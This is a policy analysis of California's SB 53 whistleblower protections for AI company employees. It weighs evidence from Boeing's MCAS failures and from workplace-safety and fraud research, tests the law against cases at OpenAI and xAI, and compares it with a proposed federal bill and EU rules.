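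Other people at Boeing knew about parts of the problem. The House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a result he considered catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of Boeing's "authorized representatives", employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, knew of the result and did not tell the agency. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the weakness behind both crashes.

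The Boeing case is much stronger evidence of a dangerous information gap than anything known about OpenAI. The FAA had far more power over Boeing than California has over AI companies, and it still lacked facts that might have saved hundreds of lives.

It is less clear that whistleblower protection would have closed the gap. The authorized representatives could already report directly to the regulator but did not. Fear may be part of the reason. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But the knowledge was also scattered. An employee who knew about the slow response in the simulator may not have known that one broken sensor could cause the same emergency in flight, and protection can't help someone who doesn't realise there is anything to report.

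Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the 737, did speak up before the crashes. In June 2018 he urged the head of the programme to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing continued production. Investigators attributed the crashes mainly to the MCAS software, not to the manufacturing problems he had described. A regulator who took his warning seriously could have inspected the factory thoroughly and still missed the flaw in the software.

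### Protection from retaliation

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation, but it doesn't pay them for reporting, and it guarantees an anonymous channel only inside the company. Studies of whistleblowing often mix these three measures, so a finding about one of them may be weak evidence about SB 53.

The best evidence on protection alone comes from workplace safety. Starting in the 1970s, courts in most US states ruled that employers could not fire workers for doing things that public policy protects, such as claiming compensation for an injury or reporting a hazard. Because the courts acted in different years, *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) could compare states that had adopted the rule with states that hadn't yet. It found that the rule reduced injury rates by 11–13%. The effect appeared within about a year and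 lasted for several years. Outside the construction industry, the safety violations that inspectors found were also less serious after the change, which suggests that employers had made their workplaces safer.

Whistleblower statutes, which resemble SB 53 more closely than the court rulings do, had a smaller and less certain effect. In the simplest comparison they reduced injuries by about 8%, but the result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The statutes worked better where workers could sue for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer as well as compensate the worker. SB 53's whistleblower chapter doesn't mention punitive damages. But California's courts recognise the broader rule, and an employee fired for a report that SB 53 protects might also be able to sue under it.

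The study can't separate the two kinds of protected action in the court rulings, so some of the improvement may have come from injury claims. But other evidence suggests that fear of losing a job keeps people quiet about hazards. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly for workers, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which then found more violations. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. Unemployment benefits would make little difference to an AI researcher with a million dollars in locked-up equity, but the same reasoning suggests that threats to that equity would strongly discourage reporting.

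Evidence from corporate fraud is less encouraging. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of public companies new protection, yet Dyck and colleagues found that the employees' share of fraud discoveries then fell from 18% to 13%. This is weak evidence that the protection failed, since the period after the law was short and the share could have fallen simply because auditors were finding more. Still, Dyck and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why such a law might disappoint, which is that keeping a job is little comfort to someone whose colleagues shun her and whose career has stalled.

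Limits on non-disclosure agreements seem to have clearer effects. California, New Jersey and Illinois barred companies from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) found that workers then posted more negative information about their employers online, made more complaints to federal agencies, and became less likely to hide details of their identity when they criticised an employer. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that press coverage of affected companies increased and became more negative. An early draft of *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace safety also improved.

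These results support SB 53's ban on contracts that block protected reports. But SB 53's effect may be smaller because, unlike the state laws, it doesn't free workers to speak in public, where other workers and journalists could hear them.

### What payment adds

Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The difference remained after they accounted for how heavily the government regulated each industry and how many layers of management its companies had.

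*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) better isolates the effect of money. It uses more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 and three appeals court decisions that made whistleblowing more profitable in some parts of the country. The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the cases there for longer and joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled. If the money had mainly attracted baseless claims, the share that settled should have fallen.

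They also estimated that whistleblowers earned about $6,500 a year less in the long run than similar colleagues, while the expected reward was about $140,000. Ignoring interest, the reward would cover the loss for more than 21 years. Outcomes looked worse in the earlier study by Dyck and colleagues, where 82% of named employees said they had been fired, pushed out or given very different duties, but that figure comes from only 17 people.

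An AI researcher could lose far more than $6,500 a year. If California paid whistleblowers 15–30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, the reward would be $150,000 to $300,000, far less than the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to give up. Lawmakers would also have to decide how much to pay for a warning that prevented a disaster, since there would be no stolen money to recover and perhaps no violation to fine.

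### Anonymous reports inside the company

Public companies in the United States have had to provide an anonymous way to report accounting concerns since 2002. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made through such systems at more than 1,000 companies. More than half were about harassment, discrimination and other personnel matters, while 8.1% were about workplace safety and only 0.7% were about accounting, the reason the law requires these systems. An AI company's channel will probably also receive mostly personnel complaints, and whoever reviews them will have to pick out the rare report about a dangerous model.

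Companies that received more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and lower government fines. Stubben and Welch's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) summarizes an earlier version of the study. In that version, companies whose reporting systems were one standard deviation more active than average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. The likely explanation is that managers learned of problems early enough to fix them. But the study can't rule out that better-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less.

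This evidence also doesn't separate the effect of anonymity from the effects of a reporting system's other features. People value anonymity, since more than a third of the employees who exposed frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample concealed their names. But anonymity may protect employees less at an AI company. If only six people knew that managers had skipped a test, an anonymous report about it would leave six suspects.

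Many employees don't use a formal channel. When whistleblowers in the ACFE survey reported to a person instead, they most often chose their direct supervisor, a route that SB 53 also protects.

### The cost of mistaken reports

Making it easier to report misconduct can increase the number of reports without merit as well as valid ones. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which protection led participants to report more misbehaviour. But reports without merit made the people playing prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent that the protection was supposed to create.

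For example, suppose an office has time to investigate ten reports a year and receives ten, of which five are right. It finds five problems. A new law then brings in ten more reports, of which two are right. If the office can't tell which reports are stronger and picks ten of the twenty at random, it will find an average of 3.5 problems, even though employees have reported seven.

The legal standard affects how much harm false reports do. An earlier version of the experiment, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017), compared protecting employees based on what they believe with requiring supporting facts. The stricter rule reduced the harm from false reports. SB 53 combines the two approaches, with a looser standard for the internal channel than for reports to the Attorney General.

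Weak reports also cost companies money. Kuang, Lee and Qin, in *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that companies facing allegations paid significantly higher audit fees whether or not the allegations had substance. Some of that expense may be worthwhile, because even an unfounded claim can prompt auditors and directors to look more carefully.

It is hard to say how common mistaken reports are. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that only 30% of whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act ended in a settlement, but a true claim can fail for lack of evidence. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frivolous shareholder suits was lower in healthcare, where rewards were available, than in other industries. SB 53 offers no reward that might tempt employees to make weak reports, though someone who expects to be fired might still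 make one in the hope of protection.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Fraud is illegal, and investigators can usually establish afterwards whether it happened. An AI lab may create a catastrophic risk without breaking any law, and the harm may never occur even if the warning was reasonable. Suppose that 100 employees each report a danger that has a one in 100 chance of causing a disaster. On average, 99 of them will appear to have raised a false alarm, although all 100 were right about the risk. Researchers and courts could not use outcomes to separate the good reports from the bad, as researchers do with fraud.

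The evidence from fraud cases applies best to reports that a company has violated SB 53's disclosure rules, because records or witnesses can often show, for example, whether the company ran a test that its framework required. It applies less well to reports of a "specific and substantial danger", where the Attorney General's staff may have to judge a disagreement between experts about a technology the staff don't know well.

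Boeing's case falls in between. The danger in MCAS was uncertain before the crashes, but engineers could have put pilots in a simulator, simulated a sensor failure and measured what happened. Some AI dangers can be tested in a similar way, such as whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. It is much harder to test others, such as whether a model would evade human control in circumstances nobody has yet created, and an employee who reports one may have little evidence except her judgement.

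## Would SB 53 have protected the people in these cases?

SB 53 would have clearly protected few of the people whose cases supporters use to justify it. A safety researcher leaving OpenAI could have reported a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, but the company could still have banned her from criticising it in public. The law would not have protected anyone for talking to a reporter, and it probably would not have covered contractors. It would have most helped a researcher who wrote to the board about security, though OpenAI could have disputed nearly every part of his claim.

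A person has a retaliation claim under the new chapter only if she is a covered employee and reports a covered subject to a recipient on the statute's list. The rules on contracts matter separately because a contract can stop someone from reporting at all. Suppose SB 53 had been in force in 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI had counted as a large frontier developer.

### A departing employee told to sign

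William Saunders would probably have been a covered employee while he worked at OpenAI. His team studied how to keep control of future AI systems, and SB 53 counts a harmful loss of control as a critical safety incident. Daniel Kokotajlo's job as a governance researcher is a less obvious fit, though LawAI thinks the definition likely covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way.

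OpenAI's exit papers banned all criticism, which would have included a critical report to the Attorney General. OpenAI could have complied with SB 53 by adding an exception for protected reports and keeping the rest of the lifelong ban. Gantt is right in *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* that companies can't use broad non-disclosure agreements to defeat the law's protections, but Kokotajlo wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public.

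SB 53 is unclear about people who have already left, since its definition of a covered employee does not mention them. If a researcher signs her exit papers before her last day, the ban on silencing contracts applies to her. OpenAI gave people with vested equity up to 60 days to sign, so some might have signed after leaving, and the company could have argued that they were no longer employees. It could make the same argument when enforcing an old contract against someone who left years ago. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, and the contract ban would achieve little if it stopped applying the day an employee left, so a court might well side with the former employee. A search found no ruling on this question.

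SB 53 also doesn't directly address the threat to vested equity. It bans retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" information, whereas OpenAI threatened people for refusing to sign. If the company had added the exception for protected reports, SB 53 would not have stopped it from making vested equity conditional on a promise of public silence. But cancelling equity to punish a protected report would probably count as retaliation, because the chapter doesn't limit the forms retaliation can take. One clause excludes losses in the value of stock, but only when calculating the damage from a catastrophe. The San Francisco Public Press misread it as preventing whistleblowers from suing over such losses.

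### A researcher who speaks to the press

The new chapter would not have protected the staff who told The Washington Post about the rushed GPT-4o tests, because newspapers are not on its list of recipients for protected disclosures. OpenAI could also have enforced its confidentiality agreements against them.

Calling the Attorney General instead might not have protected the testers. They had expected GPT-4o to pass, so they could hardly have claimed that it posed a substantial danger. They would have needed to report a violation of SB 53, and whether there was one would have depended on what OpenAI had promised about testing in its framework.

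Kokotajlo's account of the GPT-4 test in India fits the law better. If the framework had required the joint safety board's approval, running the test without it would have been a violation, and hearing about the test from colleagues might have given him reasonable cause to report it. But he told a reporter after he had left the company.

### A memo to the board about security

Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI formally warned him for sending some directors a memo about weak security, and that the company later cited the memo when it fired him. He worked on the same team as Saunders, so he was probably a covered employee.

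Aschenbrenner's concern, security, is harder to fit into the statute. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from how a company stores a model, so it could cover the risk that a foreign government steals a model and uses it to build a biological weapon. In 2023, though, studies suggested that AI models were not much more dangerous than search engines, so OpenAI could have argued that a theft would not have led to a catastrophe. That argument would be weaker for today's models. Aschenbrenner could also have reported a violation if OpenAI's security had fallen short of its framework. Poor security would not have been a violation if the framework described it accurately.

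It is also uncertain whether he reported to someone the law covers. A covered employee may report to "a person with authority over" them. The board as a whole has authority over everyone at a company, but an individual director usually doesn't give orders to staff. If he had used the internal channel that SB 53 requires, the company would have had to pass his report to the directors within three months, unless he had accused them of wrongdoing.

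If he had overcome these obstacles, the rules of proof would have helped him greatly. By his account, the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for sharing a planning document with three outside researchers. SB 53 would not have protected that sharing, so the case might have depended on how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar documents. Without SB 53, he would first have had to identify a law that OpenAI's weak security violated.

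### A complaint to a federal agency

SB 53 covers reports to federal authorities, so the SEC was an accepted recipient for the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements. But the complaint was about a breach of securities rules, which the new chapter doesn't cover unless it is also a breach of SB 53. Section 1102.5 already protected employees who reported that kind of violation to a government agency.

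The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. SB 53 bars the company from putting such a term in a covered employee's new contract. The clause that protects section 1102.5 reports forbids entering into such contracts but doesn't mention enforcing them, so its effect on contracts signed before 2026 is unclear. It also doesn't protect employees outside the covered group.

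Saunders took his concerns to a Senate subcommittee. Both LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, doubt whether SB 53's term "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this matters less because the federal Attorney General would qualify as a federal authority anyway.

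### A contractor who tests models

A contractor hired to look for dangerous behaviour in a model might find exactly what SB 53 is meant to encourage people to report, but the law probably does not cover her. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract could try to persuade a court that she is really an employee.

Staff at outside evaluators such as METR have a weaker argument. The definition refers to "an employee" without saying whose, so a lawyer could argue that it includes an evaluator's employees. But the legislature deliberately removed contractors from the bill, so a court would probably conclude that the definition covers only the developer's own staff. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, point out that a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from taking an ignored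 warning to the board, a regulator or the public.

| Person | Covered employee? | Covered subject? | Covered recipient? | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departing employee told to sign | Probably, if in a safety role; unclear after leaving | Only a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Government and managers, not the public | It can't block protected reports but can ban public criticism |
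| Researcher who speaks to the press | Probably | Depends largely on the company's framework | No | Confidentiality terms still apply |
| Researcher who writes to the board about security | Probably | Arguable | Arguable | It can't block a protected report |
| Employee who complains to the SEC about contracts | Not necessary under section 1102.5 | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Yes | A covered employee's new contract can't block the complaint |
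| Contractor who tests models | Probably not | Possibly | Depends whom she tells | SB 53 probably doesn't stop the company from requiring silence |

### The September 2025 narrowing

Earlier drafts would have treated the contractor differently because, according to the San Francisco Public Press, they protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The last amendments, made between 2 and 5 September, limited the new chapter to covered employees.

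The change matters most for dangers that involve no violation of law. Suppose an engineer who builds consumer products notices that a model gives expert help with a pathogen, and the company has fully followed its framework. The new chapter would protect a colleague on the safety team who reported this to the Attorney General, but it would not protect the engineer for making the same report.

Some amendments weakened the law, but at least one strengthened it. An earlier version set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the final law halved that number.

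Nobody has established who asked for the whistleblower protections to be narrowed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns", and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected in July to covering contractors. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm whistleblowers might do to them. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade association, and said Anthropic had provided "technical assistance".

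Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late changes, and his spokesperson said the office was unable to name those involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows but doesn't require it to withhold them. The evidence that industry wanted narrower protections is good, but it doesn't show which company or association proposed the final wording, or whether Wiener's office wrote it as a compromise.

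### Is the threshold for danger too high?

LawAI's main objection to the danger ground is that employees can't easily tell whether a risk is large enough. The law appears to treat a risk of 49 deaths as too small to report, while New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a model that might kill hundreds of people separately over several months might not qualify. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage employees from reporting.

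The threshold of more than 50 people is less restrictive than it sounds because it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An event that killed 49 people would probably seriously injure at least two more. An employee also needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, so she doesn't lose protection if the true risk turns out to be smaller.

Uncertainty about the scale of harm is a more serious problem. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, written about an early draft, notes that something that later proves catastrophic may at first "just look odd". A researcher who sees a model behave strangely can't sensibly estimate whether it might harm 40 people or 4,000. She might reasonably decide to wait for better evidence, and the state would lose the early warning that the danger ground was supposed to provide.

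Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger that has not harmed anyone, or a breach of the framework that never will. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt, but this confuses critical safety incidents, which determine who counts as a covered employee, with the subjects an employee may report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which supported an early draft of the bill, told the newspaper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". She is right that prediction is difficult, but wrong that the test requires an employee to prove the damage in advance.

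The newspaper's comparison with other industries is better supported. Federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and cover reports of safety hazards that break no law. SB 53's protection for reporting lawful but unsafe practices is therefore new mainly for AI, though Wiener called it "a very bold new step".

### Penalties and remedies

LawAI argues that the $10,000 maximum fine for retaliation won't deter a large frontier developer. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for that category, the fine is only 0.002% of that amount.

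A lawsuit could cost a company far more than the $10,000 fine. If a company cancelled equity worth $1.7 million to punish a protected report, and a court ordered it to pay that amount, it would owe 170 times the fine. Luskin objects that the chapter doesn't specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, so employees may have to litigate over what they can recover. LawAI thinks they can claim damages under existing law. The chapter partly supports LawAI's view because it preserves every other remedy available under California law.

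But shares in a private company are hard to value. Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court applying the proposed federal protections might consider the value of lost equity too speculative, and a California court might take the same view. Luskin adds that SB 53 allows companies to require that disputes go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An employee could win and be paid without other staff learning that the company had retaliated.

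More broadly, Ganz and Koch complain that SB 53 leaves individual employees to risk their careers by reporting dangers that companies have no duty to disclose. Koch's organisation surveyed staff at leading AI labs, and every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't say how many people responded. If the finding is representative, better legal protection would achieve little until the Attorney General's office had people who could assess a technical warning. Ganz and Koch report that the office was hiring an AI expert.

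### The case for a narrow law

Gandhi defended the final version as a balance. He said that protecting too many people would sharply increase the number who might "take advantage of this in an unfair way." He also took seriously the labs' concerns about losing trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes.

The trade-secret argument is a much better reason to limit who receives reports than to limit who can make them. Protected reports go to officials or people inside the company, and the law exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. A contractor who told the Attorney General about a dangerous model would reveal no more than an employee who told him the same thing. Protecting more people does increase the chance that someone will misuse the reporting process.

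LawAI criticizes the narrow scope but identifies a better argument for it. People responsible for managing safety incidents are likely to understand the risks best, so their reports should be better informed. This matters if the Attorney General has few experts, because weak reports can take time away from strong ones. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people could make relevant reports even under the broader early draft, so an unmanageable number of reports seems unlikely.

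The argument also doesn't justify excluding contractors who test models for a living, since they may know more about a particular danger than many covered employees. Removing them is the hardest part of the narrowing to defend, unless the bill could not have passed otherwise, which neither Gandhi nor Wiener has publicly said.

### The federal bill and the European rules

Gandhi's organisation also endorsed the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is much broader than SB 53. Its sponsors cited AI companies' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

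According to Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, the federal bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, and it lists members of Congress as recipients of protected reports. That would settle most of the doubts about whether Saunders's testimony would be protected. The bill would also protect reports of security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, which describes Aschenbrenner's memo almost exactly. It would cover failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", with no minimum number of deaths. If an employee reported that a chatbot contributes to psychotic episodes, an example Gantt gives, the federal bill would probably cover her, but SB 53's danger ground would not. Under the federal bill, an employee could not waive her rights in a contract, and a company could not force her claim into arbitration.

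The bill also has gaps. It would not protect an employee who called a newspaper. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn that it could leave out evaluators contracted to test models and employees who report violations of state AI law. They also want the bill to name equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation, because courts might not read the current wording to include them.

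Congress had not passed the bill by late 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that agreement on AI rules was still hard to reach and that President Trump opposed regulation. Senators Grassley and Coons had proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill. That bill was still before Congress in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the armed services committees. A search did not find what happened to the amendment.

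Federal law could also weaken California's protections. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposal to bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." If that displaced SB 53's disclosure rules, employees would no longer have violations of those rules to report. For this reason, the signatories of a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) supported the federal whistleblower bill but refused to accept it in exchange for such a ban.

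European Union rules can protect people who go to the press after official channels fail. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill does this. LawAI notes that the EU rules also protect whistleblowers' relatives. This could matter in the San Francisco Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI and a company might punish one partner for what the other reported. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to the EU AI Office, which has opened a whistleblowing channel. An employee in San Francisco who did so would have no protection under SB 53's new chapter, because the office is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority.

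### Use of the protections in 2026

Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year. A company that sends individual notices has to decide which employees are covered, which it can avoid by posting a notice instead. An employee who receives an individual notice has useful evidence that she is covered. A search found no published notices under the law.

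The Attorney General has published no figures on how many AI employees have used the state's whistleblower hotline. A search found no lawsuit brought under the new chapter.

The closest case is *Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which former xAI engineer Devin Kim filed on 9 June. He says xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned its leaders that its Grok chatbot posed discrimination and public safety risks, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). His claims rest on section 1102.5 and other existing law. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* reports that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings, so he could hardly have used the new chapter, which took effect in 2026. Even if xAI had dismissed him after that, he would have had to show that his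 job made him a covered employee and that the risks were catastrophic. Discrimination would not have met the second requirement.

Two disputes at OpenAI arose after the law took effect, and SB 53 fits neither well. Sayidali and colleagues write that the company fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Child safety is not one of the catastrophic risks in the statute, so to be protected she would probably have needed to show that she had reported a violation of law.

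One of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. All three might have been covered employees, but SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include outside evaluators like METR, even when the company has invited them to investigate. The researchers would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI was also punishing them for concerns they had raised with their managers.

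The first official evidence should come from the Attorney General's summary of covered employees' reports, due in January 2027. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or an employee's confidentiality. It doesn't have to include reports that employees made to managers or federal agencies, or reports from anyone who isn't a covered employee. If it shows no reports, safety staff could have found nothing serious enough to report, resolved their concerns internally, or not trusted the state to help.
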